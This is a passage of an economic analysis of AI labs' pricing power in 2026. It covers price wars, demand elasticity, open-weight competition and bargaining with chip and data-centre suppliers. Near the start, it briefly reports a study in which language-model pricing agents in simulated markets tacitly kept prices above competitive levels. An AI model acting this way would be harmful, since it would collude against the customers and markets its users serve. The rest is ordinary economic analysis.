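A and B would both be better off if they left their prices at $10, and they don't need to meet secretly to do so. In Bertrand's example each sets its price once, whereas real labs set prices repeatedly and can see each other's. A lab that cuts to $9 earns $7,000 that day instead of $4,000. If its rival responds the next morning and the price falls to $2, the first lab is worse off by the end of the second day. Knowing this, both may keep their prices at $10.

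Software can arrive at the same result. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) describes experiments in simulated markets where language models that could see their rivals' prices kept their own above the competitive level. The products were simple, and the experiments are not evidence that AI labs do this.

Narayanan and Kapur think frontier labs are highly unlikely to raise prices together, because weaker models compete so fiercely with frontier ones. Garicano and Saa-Requejo make the same point with prices from May 2026. MiniMax M2.5, then the most used Chinese model, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. If the frontier labs all raised their prices, many customers could switch to a model like MiniMax M2.5.

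Competition from open models limits what frontier labs can charge, but the limit may be quite high. Buyers can pay more for a frontier model up to the value of its extra quality, and some evidently still bought one at nearly 22 times the open model's price. Three labs could hold their prices steady well below that limit and still earn a good margin.

Private discounts are probably a bigger obstacle. Large customers negotiate their own terms, so a lab can undercut its rivals without changing its published price, and the rivals may not find out for months. So I expect list prices to hold up better than the prices big companies pay.

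### Railways, airlines and chip factories

Narayanan and Kapur also looked at the history of six industries that needed huge investment before they could sell anything: railways, electricity, telecoms, airlines, cloud computing and chip fabrication. In the first four, the companies that built the capacity ended up with thin margins or went bankrupt, and most of the benefit went to their customers. In telecoms, the most dramatic case, fibre capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years around the late 1990s, prices crashed, and investors lost roughly $2 trillion.

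Cloud computing and chip fabrication turned out differently. Cloud providers made it hard for customers to leave by offering specialised services, charging for moving data out and signing minimum-spend contracts. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, came close to a monopoly. Narayanan and Kapur conclude that a capital-intensive business can keep good margins only if it becomes more like software or has very few competitors.

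Mihir Kshirsagar, Narayanan's colleague at Princeton, reads the same history differently. He argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that railways, electricity companies and telecoms firms failed to capture more of the value largely because of legal and practical limits. American railways had to carry everyone's goods at rates based on weight and distance, so they couldn't charge a farmer more for a valuable harvest. The railways also knew little about which farms were doing well, and regulators stopped them from extending their dominance into other businesses. AI companies face few such limits. They can see how customers use their models, and they can launch competing products.

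Each explanation fits a different period. Regulation can't explain the many railway failures of the 1870s, because Congress didn't pass the Interstate Commerce Act until 1887, and by Kshirsagar's account it took nearly two more decades to have much effect. Regulation does help explain why the surviving railways didn't become far more profitable later, when seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track. For AI, this suggests that competition will hold down profits as long as several labs remain at the frontier. If only one or two survive, the railways are a poor guide, because no regulator currently caps what a lab can charge.

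Another difference, according to Kshirsagar, is that railway track lasts for decades, while AI chips have a useful life of one to three years. A glut of chips would therefore clear much sooner than a glut of track, which can depress prices for a generation. But his estimate looks too short. The H100 came out in 2022, yet Nishball and colleagues found that the price of renting one for a year rose 40% between October 2025 and spring 2026.

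### The $16–32 trillion sum

Could labs accept thin margins and make up for them in volume? Narayanan and Kapur say the numbers don't work. They take an estimated $4–8 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure, assume that the industry has to recoup it over five years, and allow a net margin of 5%:

$4 trillion ÷ 5 years ÷ 0.05 = $16 trillion a year

The higher estimate gives $32 trillion, about a quarter of the world's GDP.

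The arithmetic is right, but the calculation counts the investment twice. Net margin is what remains after all costs, including chips and data centres, whose cost companies spread over the years they expect to use them. A company that breaks even has therefore already recovered its spending on equipment. Revenue of $16–32 trillion would pay for the infrastructure and earn the same amount again as profit, so investors would double their money in five years.

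A better version starts from the yearly cost of the infrastructure, $0.8–1.6 trillion. If that is half of the industry's total costs, and revenue has to exceed costs by enough to leave a 5% margin, the industry needs

$0.8 trillion ÷ 0.5 ÷ 0.95 ≈ $1.7 trillion a year

or $3.4 trillion at the higher estimate. The one-half is a guess, but no reasonable figure gets back to $16 trillion. Kshirsagar and Chen (2025), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, give numbers of a similar size. They cite an estimate by the consultancy Bain that AI companies will be $800 billion a year short of the revenue they need in 2030, and raise it to more than $1.5 trillion by assuming that chips wear out faster.

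Even the corrected figure of $1.7 trillion is about fifteen times what customers outside China spent on generative AI in the year to June 2026, which the analyst Azeem Azhar estimates at $110 billion in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*. The Atlanta Fed (2026) expects private companies in the US to spend about $280 billion on AI of all kinds this year. Growing revenue fifteenfold would be hard but conceivable, whereas reaching $16 trillion would take nearly 150-fold growth.

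### Staying ahead

Nicolas accepts most of the commodity argument but rejects its conclusion. Any model becomes a commodity within months, as others match it and its price collapses, but by then the lab is selling a better one. Anthropic and OpenAI release a new model every eight weeks or so, about half the time that open models need to catch up. Customers pay for whichever model is best at the moment, and the best model stays scarce even as older ones become commodities.

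For this to be profitable, a lead has to last long enough to repay what it cost. The break-even calculation is the same as for any model, except that it counts only the extra margin a lab earns by being ahead. A's better agent earns $2 a job until B catches up, so at 100 million jobs a month, a model that cost $1 billion to develop needs a five-month lead to break even.

Recovering the cost of training also gets harder each year. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate that the cost of a frontier training run has multiplied by about 2.4 every year since 2016. At that rate, A's next model would cost $2.4 billion, and A would need a twelve-month lead to recover it unless it won more customers or offered a bigger improvement. Anthropic's rapid growth has covered the rising cost so far, while OpenAI's GPT-5 probably didn't repay its development.

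Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare the labs to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed rescuing because it had put all the revenue from its invention into staying ahead of competitors. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) are more optimistic about the same strategy in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*. They expect Anthropic to use its high margins to pay for models that extend its lead.

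Nicolas measures a lab's lead against open models, but the lab also competes with other frontier labs. If Anthropic and OpenAI are both four months ahead of the open models and customers see no difference between the two, they can still undercut each other down to cost. To earn the extra margin, a lab must be ahead of its closest competitor or better suited to some customers. The horizontal differences that Demirer and colleagues found therefore matter to Nicolas's argument too, because they let two labs be ahead at once without destroying each other's profits.

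A lab can also stay ahead only while models keep improving. In October 2025 Kshirsagar and Chen thought that models were already reaching a plateau, but progress in 2026 has shown that they were wrong. If progress does slow, competitors will have time to catch up, helped by training smaller models to imitate the outputs of larger ones. Nicolas's view and that of Narayanan and Kapur may then each be right for different years. Investors' returns would depend on how much profit a lab can make before the slowdown.

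### If AI speeds up AI research

A lab's lead could also grow. If models help to build their successors, the lab with the best model does research faster, which gives it a still better model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo treat this as the extreme form of a learning curve, where a company improves by doing more of something. Google's search engine beat Microsoft's partly because more searches produced better results, which attracted more searches. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that labs will gain as much from their customers as Google did, because customers usually don't let labs train on their data, but they think coding may be an exception.

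Narayanan and Kapur call it highly implausible that one or more labs will suddenly pull away. But they mostly argue that investors and policymakers can't count on this happening and need a plan in case it doesn't. That is sensible advice, but it isn't evidence about how likely the scenario is. A lab could also escape the commodity trap without a sudden leap if its lead grew by a few months.

The lead grows if AI speeds up the leader's research more than its competitor's. Suppose the leader is four months ahead, and AI makes its research 50% faster while the competitor's speed stays the same. After a year, the leader has done eighteen months' worth of work and the competitor twelve, so the lead has grown from four months to ten. But if both labs speed up by 50%, the competitor covers the four-month gap in less than three months, and the leader has less time to earn back its training costs.

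Selling the model makes the second outcome more likely, because competitors can buy access and use it in their own research. A lab could keep its best model to itself for a while, but it would give up sales in the months when that model is furthest ahead and worth the most.

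## Pricing power over customers: evidence from 2026

A lab has pricing power if it can profitably hold its price above the cost of supply. How far above depends on how customers react, which economists measure with the price elasticity of demand, ε. This is roughly the percentage of sales a seller loses when it raises its price by 1%.

Suppose a lab sells 1,000 agent jobs a day at $10 each, and each job costs $2 in inference. Raising the price by 1%, or 10 cents, brings in about $100 more a day. If ε is 2, the lab also loses 20 jobs and the $8 it made on each, or $160. The rise doesn't pay, and the lab would do better to cut its price. Gain and loss balance when

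(p − c) / p = 1 / ε

where p is the price and c is the marginal cost. The left side is the markup as a share of the price. With a cost of $2, the most profitable price falls quickly as customers become more sensitive:

| ε | Most profitable price | Markup as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | $10.00 | 80% |
| 2 | $4.00 | 50% |
| 5 | $2.50 | 20% |
| 20 | $2.11 | 5% |

In Bertrand competition between identical sellers, ε is infinite and the markup is zero. Anthropic's 85% gross margin would match an ε of about 1.2, but only if its average serving cost is close to its marginal cost and it sets prices to maximise today's profit. Neither condition is certain. A lab that is short of compute has to turn one customer away to serve another, so the real cost of one more job is higher than the cost in its accounts. A lab that wants to grow may also charge less than the price that maximises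 today's profit.

### How sensitive are customers?

Comparing cheap models with expensive ones to estimate ε hides much of the effect of price, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, made this comparison. It found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use, and took this as a sign that the leading labs have pricing power.

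Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. Their data contain 32,539 observations, each covering one host, one model and one day. Without controlling for differences between models, they estimated ε at 0.55. Comparing hosts of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08, and also controlling for lasting differences between hosts and daily swings in each model's popularity raised it to 1.11.

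Even an elasticity of 1.11 is probably too low for the long run. By the formula above, a host facing it would charge ten times its cost, which is hard to believe when twenty companies offer the same model. The margin of error is wide (roughly 0.7 to 1.5), and the method measures only the response of customers who react within days. OpenRouter's own software also chooses the host for some requests, partly on price.

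The estimate doesn't apply to Claude or GPT either. Closed models cost nearly the same wherever they are sold, so there is too little price variation for the method to work. For those models, the best evidence is what happened when the labs changed their prices in 2026.

### The price of a capability and the price of the best model

The price of a fixed level of capability falls fast. Demirer and colleagues found that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 became about a thousand times cheaper in two years, which means the price halved roughly every ten weeks. But *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that flagship models were the exception to the general decline in prices, because models that reason at length before answering sell at a large premium.

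A lab can withstand the first trend as long as its customers keep upgrading. If last year's $10 model sells for $1 today but most buyers have moved to a new $10 model, revenue per token has hardly changed. This is roughly what happened in 2025. The average price paid on OpenRouter stayed close to $1 per million input tokens all year, and labs usually launched a new version at the price of the old one. They rarely changed the price of a model already on sale. Weighted by use, prices changed in 0.9% of weeks for closed models and 10.5% for open-weight ones.

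In 2026, the average price of tokens started to fall, first among developers who switch models often. Prices on OpenRouter dropped about 15% in the first three months of the year, while YipitData, which sells data on corporate spending, saw no meaningful change in what large companies paid through the big clouds. The decline then became more widespread. American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents in early September, a fall of 41%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

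Some of that 41% fall came from price cuts and some from customers choosing cheaper models. Frontier models' share of tokens dropped from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in early September, and some businesses told Ramp they had made a cheaper model the default for the whole company. The 41% therefore overstates how much any one model's price fell. It is still a fair measure of what labs earn per token, and it shows that customers were no longer moving to more expensive models fast enough to keep the average steady.

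### The price war of summer 2026

In July, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot all released strong models within eight days. SpaceX's Grok 4.5 cost less than half as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and was competitive with it on coding benchmarks, according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*. OpenAI and Anthropic then began cutting their own prices. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the announcements in order. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, and "cached" is the discounted rate for text the model has already read in the same conversation.

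| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cached | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 | Same as GPT-5.5 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 | New small model |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | Launch offer, permanent from 10 August |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 | New model |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 | Cut by 80% |
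| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 | Cut for three months |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 0.25 | Cached rate down 75% from Fable 5 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 | New flagship |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | Half the discounted price of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | Half the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna |
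| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 | 20% below Opus 5, cached rate down 60% |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 | Cached rate halved |

Woolf's timeline ends there, so it doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Prices in general kept falling after September. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) that the average price per token in Ramp's data dropped another 21% in about a month.

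Prices fell furthest for small and mid-sized models. An engineer's request with 40,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens cost 6.4 cents on Luna in June and 0.6 cents in late September. The same request on Sol fell from 32 cents to 12 cents. Sonnet 5's price stayed the same only because Anthropic dropped a planned increase, which is also a sign of weak pricing power.

The price of the best model on sale rose during 2026. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 in June, twice what Anthropic charged for Opus 4.6 in the spring. Fable 5.1 cost the same in September, and OpenAI matched both figures with Astra.

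Fable 5.1's unchanged list price is a little misleading, because cached input got cheaper and an agent, which rereads the whole conversation at every step, uses mostly cached input. Woolf reckons that cached text makes up 96–99% of a coding agent's spending, so Fable 5.1 costs 70–75% less to use than Fable 5. That estimate looks too high, given Anthropic's statement that Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5. Opus's main prices fell by 20% and its cached price by 60%, so a 40% saving implies that cached text was about half of the bill. On the same mix, Fable 5.1 would be a bit under 40% cheaper than Fable 5, which is still a big cut.

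A lab may not be able to charge $50 for the best model for long. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Fable 5.1, which it released three weeks earlier at two and a half times the price. Woolf found GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to Astra, which came out 26 days earlier and cost five times as much. In both cases the cheaper model came from the lab that made the expensive one, probably because each lab preferred to undercut its own flagship rather than wait for its competitor to do it.

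This also counts against the idea that a few labs could quietly keep their prices up together. The labs watched each other closely enough to do that, but they cut prices instead, and on 22 September they released cheaper models within hours of each other.

*What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are passing on savings from more efficient software. If those savings fully explain the price cuts, the companies' margins may be safe. When the price elasticity of demand (ε) is constant, the most profitable price falls in proportion to cost, so the percentage markup stays the same. This explanation is plausible for Opus 5.5, a new model that needs less compute than its predecessor. It is much less plausible for GPT-5.6 Luna, because the cost of serving an existing model is unlikely to fall by 80% in five weeks. Most of Luna's price cut probably came out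 of OpenAI's markup.

Anthropic's accounts don't yet show how much pricing power it has over customers. It lost $600 million to price cuts and discounts in the third quarter, only 3–4% of revenue, but Opus 5.5 went on sale just eight days before the quarter ended, so the fourth quarter will be the first full test.

### Who switched, and to what

In May, Anthropic's models did 57% of the coding work of several hundred engineers at Rippling, which sells HR software, and OpenAI's did 16%. The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* reports that the order has since reversed and presents this as a result of OpenAI's lower prices. Coding is probably the easiest kind of work to move between models, because in many coding tools a developer can change models with one setting and soon see whether the new one writes working code.

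Rippling is only one company, and data on the whole market point the other way. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies share 70% of the $34 billion that businesses spent on AI coding tools this year, and that the leader (presumably Anthropic) is still pulling ahead. Both findings can be true, because a lab that charges more per token can lose much of the work while keeping its share of spending.

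In October, 44.8% of American businesses on Ramp's platform paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, each about one percentage point more than in August. These shares look very stable, but Ramp counts a business as a customer if it pays anything at all. Rippling would have counted as a customer of both labs in May and would still count now, so this measure would not show any of the change. Spending on tokens is more informative, and in October it grew 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic.

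Older data suggest that most companies habitually rely on one model. Demirer and colleagues found that in mid-2025, just over half of the customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud used a single model in a given month. Most of the others gave more than 90% of their work to one model and seemed to be only trying out the rest. Such a company may not react to a small price difference for months, then move nearly all its work at once.

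Some barriers to switching labs have grown as agents have become common. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points to stored memory, document stores and cached conversations, none of which move easily to another lab, and argues that this friction can increase even while token prices fall. For example, rereading a cached conversation of 200,000 tokens costs 4 cents on Opus 5.5, while moving it to GPT-6.1 Sol means paying the full input price once, which is 40 cents. The extra cost is enough to discourage switching in the middle of a job, but it won't stop a company from starting new jobs with another lab.

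Customers may switch most often from a lab's best model to its second best, so the lab keeps the customer but earns less. Ramp found that the growth in tokens came mostly from cheaper models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet. In September, frontier models took 67.7% of spending on about 45% of the tokens, which means that labs earned about 60% less per token on other models. The shift paused in October, when frontier models' share of spending rose to 69.5%.

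### How an open-weight model caps the price

Ramp found that at most 6.4% of the businesses that buy AI use open-weight models. The true share is probably lower, because Ramp counts everyone who uses a routing service as an open-weight user, and those services sell closed models too. Even with few users, open models can hold down the labs' prices if the labs' customers could switch to them.

Say a frontier lab's agent does a job in a way that is worth $12 to the buyer. An open-weight model does it less well, so that the result is worth $10, and hosts compete its price down to 50 cents. Changing supplier would cost the buyer another $1 a job in testing and rewriting. Then

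lab's highest price = open model's price + value of the better result + switching cost

which is $0.50 + $2 + $1 = $3.50. At $3.49 every buyer stays with the lab and the open model has no market share at all. Without the open model, the lab could have charged nearly $12. If someone then publishes an open model whose work is worth $11, the cap drops to $2.50, and the open model's share is still zero. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, says of open models that "they don't need to win market share to set the price".

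Luna is the clearest case so far. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, had been selling its small V4 Flash model since April at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. OpenAI announced the 80% cut with a chart of quality against cost per task, and Woolf points out that at its old price, Luna would have lost to another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro. By late September, OpenAI had come down to about the open model's price, with the engineer's request costing 0.6 cents on GPT-6 Luna and 0.7 cents on V4 Flash.

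The cap is much looser for the most capable models. The same request costs 60 cents on Astra, about 90 times its price on V4 Flash, and some customers evidently think the better model is worth the difference. Open models near the frontier aren't especially cheap either. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it expensive for anyone to run. The cap can't fall below the cost of hosting the model that sets it.

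How much of the market have open-weight models actually won? It depends on where you look:

| Source | Date | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues (OpenRouter) | August 2025 | 45% | – |
| Demirer and colleagues (OpenRouter) | December 2025 | 25% | – |
| Tunguz (OpenRouter) | June 2026 | 69% | – |
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% | under 4% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
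| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | nearly 9% |

The June figure for OpenRouter comes from Tunguz, a venture capitalist, and covers only models named in the site's rankings, so it isn't strictly comparable with the rows above it. Vercel runs a gateway that gives developers access to many models. Both services attract people who like to switch models, and neither handles traffic that goes straight to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The trend in 2026 is still clearly upwards. Vercel's July figures imply that an open-weight token cost less than a fifth as much as a closed one, so even a large share of tokens brings in little money.

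Nagle and Yue tried to measure how much customers pay to stay with closed models. In OpenRouter's 2025 data, they identified closed models that were more expensive and scored lower than an open model, and calculated what users would have saved by switching. Average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. They estimated that the saving across the whole market would have been $24.8 billion for the year, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

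In the formula above, that is an estimate of the switching cost plus whatever benchmarks fail to measure, such as reliability, support, or unease about a Chinese supplier. It is best read as the most users could save, because some of those unmeasured qualities are surely worth paying for. The labs would also have cut their prices, as OpenAI did with Luna, if many customers had started to leave.

The premium could last if it mostly reflects trust and real quality, but may shrink as buyers examine their bills more closely if it mostly reflects habit. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites evidence that some American companies are already moving work to Chinese models to save money. It argues that a lab relying mainly on selling model access could lose margin before it has built other defences, such as its own distribution or proprietary data.

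### Lower prices, higher volume

Optimists expect cheaper tokens to sell in far greater numbers. If the price falls by a fraction d, usage has to grow by a fraction d / (1 − d) to keep revenue level.

Tunguz (2026), in *A Change in AI Strategy*, writes that token use has risen 50% since July while prices have fallen 41%. Taking the two figures together,

0.59 × 1.50 = 0.885

so revenue would fall by 11.5%. Usage would have had to rise 69% to keep it level. After an 80% cut, like Luna's, usage has to grow to five times what it was.

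These figures are an illustration and shouldn't be taken as a measure of what happened. The 41% runs from March and the 50% from July, and Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter. The same sum does show how profit behaves, though. Take a lab with $100 of revenue and a gross margin of 85%, and apply the same two changes:

| | Before | After, cost per token unchanged | After, cost per token also down 41% |
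|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $88.50 | $88.50 |
| Cost of serving | $15 | $22.50 | $13.30 |
| Gross profit | $85 | $66 | $75.20 |

If the cost per token stays the same, revenue falls by 11.5% but gross profit falls by 22%, and usage would have to rise 93% to restore gross profit. So the argument that higher volume will make up for lower prices depends on costs falling about as fast as prices. It also depends on having enough compute for the extra work at a reasonable price, which Anthropic didn't have in the third quarter.

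Above all, total spending on AI has to rise when prices fall. This requires an ε above 1 for the whole market, which is harder to achieve than an ε above 1 for a single lab. When OpenAI alone cuts its price, it wins work from Anthropic, as it seems to have done at Rippling. Once Anthropic matches the cut, both gain only the new work that the lower price brings in. When SpaceX launched Grok 4.7 in September, for example, rivals wiped out much of its price advantage within 24 hours, according to *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026).

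Demirer and colleagues think the short-run elasticity of the whole market is well below 1, because much of the 1.11 they measured comes from customers moving between hosts. They accept that it could be higher over several years, as companies find new uses for cheap models. Figures for longer periods do show spending rising. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) put business spending on AI at $177 billion for the year, more than four times the figure for 2025. (Menlo invests in Anthropic.) Woolf notes that total spending on Vercel's gateway rose between April and October even though the cost per token fell by 57%, but some of that increase would have happened at any price because the gateway was growing.

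In October, Ramp's customers spent 1.65% more on AI than in September, while the price per token fell by 21%. If the two figures cover the same weeks and customers, token use grew by about 29%, just above the 27% needed to keep spending level. But some of that growth must have come from new customers and better models, so the price cuts alone probably reduced spending.

Tunguz is more hopeful about individual labs and cites OpenAI's run rate of about $70 billion as proof that cutting prices wins share. But Patience reports that the true figure was closer to $50 billion.

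The labs also need new sources of growth. Kharazian estimates that about 1% of businesses supply 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from companies, and most of them are technology and finance firms with many engineers. Engineering still accounts for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, but its share has fallen since the summer. Customer service's share grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Optimists are counting on this sort of new demand, but Kharazian expects customer service teams to choose fast, cheap models, on which the labs earn the least per token.

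## Bargaining power against suppliers of chips, data centres and electricity

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on compute. If it had paid 10% less for that compute, it would have saved nearly $1 billion and made an operating profit instead of a loss. The price a lab can negotiate depends largely on what it and its supplier could each do without a deal.

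Suppose an hour on one AI chip is worth $4 to a lab and costs a supplier $1 to provide. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. If the two are equally good at bargaining, a reasonable guess is that they split the gain:

price = (least the supplier will accept + most the lab will pay) / 2

| Situation | Supplier's minimum | Lab's maximum | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, one lab | $1 | $4 | $2.50 |
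| Another supplier offers the lab the same thing for $2 | $1 | $2 | $1.50 |
| Same offer, but switching costs the lab $1 an hour | $1 | $3 | $2.00 |
| One supplier, and another buyer offers it $3 | $3 | $4 | $3.50 |

A second supplier saves the lab a dollar an hour even if the lab never buys from it. The lab loses half that saving once it has adapted its software to the first supplier's chips, because switching would mean redoing that work. When capacity is scarce, the first supplier can charge more because it has other buyers, and the second is less useful because it probably has no spare capacity either. Anthropic had several suppliers in the third quarter and still paid a premium for compute at short notice.

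Suppliers can also become dependent on a lab. A company that has built a data centre for one lab may struggle to find another tenant, and the lab could then press for a lower rent. Suppliers and their lenders therefore want a long take-or-pay contract before construction starts.

Their size helps the labs bargain with suppliers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed compute contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. The 89% overstates their weight in the market, because Google, Amazon and Meta own many of their computers and need no contracts for them. Still, some suppliers depend heavily on one lab. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that a single customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic.

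### What an hour of compute pays for

An Nvidia H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At round, illustrative prices, it rents for $2 an hour, electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, and data centre space costs $150 a month per kilowatt.

| Part of the rent | Cost per hour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.10 | 5% |
| Building and land | $0.29 | 14% |
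| Chips, other equipment, staff and the cloud provider's profit | $1.61 | 81% |

The split roughly matches Tully's estimate that chips and other gear make up about 80% of a data centre's cost. A lab that wants cheaper compute has the most to gain from bargaining over chips.

### Chips

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Its net income was almost twice Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, so every $100 of sales cost it about $25 to supply.

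Say half of the $2 rent pays for Nvidia's equipment. If competition pushed Nvidia's gross margin down to 50%, its price would halve and the rent would fall by 50 cents. Free electricity would save the lab only 10 cents.

Part of Nvidia's bargaining power comes from software. Conversable Economist's *The AI Market Ecosystem* (2025) describes CUDA, a programming platform that has become the industry standard and works only with Nvidia's chips. Moving to another chip can mean rewriting a lot of code, which few small companies can afford. Anthropic spends on compute at a rate of about $40 billion a year, so a 10% saving would be $4 billion a year, enough to pay for a very large team of engineers.

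Anthropic has made that investment by building software that assigns work to Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, and chips from Nvidia and AMD, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic told investors that the software took years to build and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier.

However, Google controls TPUs and Amazon controls Trainium, and both companies compete with Anthropic and could put their own needs first in a shortage. TSMC makes both of these chips as well as Nvidia's, so a lab that chooses among the three still depends on a near-monopoly in manufacturing.

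Custom chips haven't yet reduced Nvidia's gross margin, which was 73.4% a year earlier. Nvidia expects it to fall to 71–72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) links rising costs to a new pricing strategy for Nvidia's next financial year. The pressure on Nvidia's margin therefore seems to come more from its suppliers than from rival chips, and Nvidia may pass some of the higher costs on to its customers.

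Nvidia's sales growth offers weak evidence of competition. Figures from secwatch.observer imply that the largest cloud and internet companies spent about 71% more on Nvidia's data centre products than a year earlier, while all other data centre customers spent 195% more. The largest companies' spending may have grown more slowly because several of them design their own chips, but it also started from a much higher level.

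Broadcom gives Anthropic another way to get chips. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom at $161.2 billion. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the terms on which Broadcom will also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards the rent. Anthropic borrows by giving Broadcom a note in place of a rent payment, so it receives no cash. Interest of 9% a year is added to the debt each quarter. The rate is 13% if Anthropic issues the note during what the agreement calls a breach period.

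Over five years, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to $1.56 billion at 9% interest and $1.90 billion at 13%. That is expensive for a company with Anthropic's cash, so the notes are probably most useful as insurance. Chip prices are blacked out in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic saves by having an alternative to Nvidia.

### Data centres and land

Data centre space has many more potential sellers than advanced chips do. TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, leases Anthropic a site, and any developer with suitable land and a power connection can compete for the next lease. Rent also affects the cost of compute less than chip prices do. At the illustrative prices above, a 20% increase in rent would raise the cost of an hour of compute by only 3%.

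The length of a lease can matter more than the rent. TeraWulf's lease runs for twenty years, which spans several generations of chips. If demand for AI grows, the lab has a site with power at a rent agreed years earlier, but if demand collapses, it is still leasing a specialised building it no longer needs.

Anthropic limits this risk through an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that partners secure the land, power and buildings and run the sites, while Anthropic leases the compute it needs. Rent under the five-year leases totals $125.2 billion before interest. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic reserves the space early and puts off committing to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". At the illustrative prices, a gigawatt of empty space costs $1.8 billion a year, compared with $12.5 billion for a gigawatt of working computers. Anthropic can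 therefore hold the space, which takes longest to build, for about a seventh of the full price.

This is still some way from owning data centres. Tully found that Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital investment in the first half of 2026, so it was renting almost everything. Narayanan and Kapur don't expect lasting profits from either data centres or selling models. But a lab could save money by cutting out a cloud provider's margin, even if its competitors did the same.

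Smaller suppliers may have trouble delivering what they have sold. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure the lease on its building. Cape Fear Advisors quote Elon Musk, who wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies that depend on AI data centres. Musk is not neutral, because SpaceX competes with those companies to sell compute. If he is right, Anthropic has fewer real alternatives to the big clouds than its list of suppliers suggests.

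### Electricity

Electricity makes up about 5% of the illustrative rent. The engineer's request to Claude cost a little over 4 cents to serve, of which about 0.2 cents would be electricity. Electricity for all of Anthropic's operations would take about 3% of revenue, so if its price doubled, Anthropic's operating margin would fall by only about three percentage points.

Waiting for a grid connection costs much more than high electricity prices. A large data centre has to wait while the local network company studies the connection and, often, builds new lines and substations, which can take years in crowded areas. A gigawatt of chips would earn $12.5 billion a year in rent and use $613 million of electricity. If the chips arrive before the power does, every idle month costs more than $1 billion in lost rent. Doubling the price of electricity for a year would add $613 million, about as much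 as the rent lost in 18 idle days.

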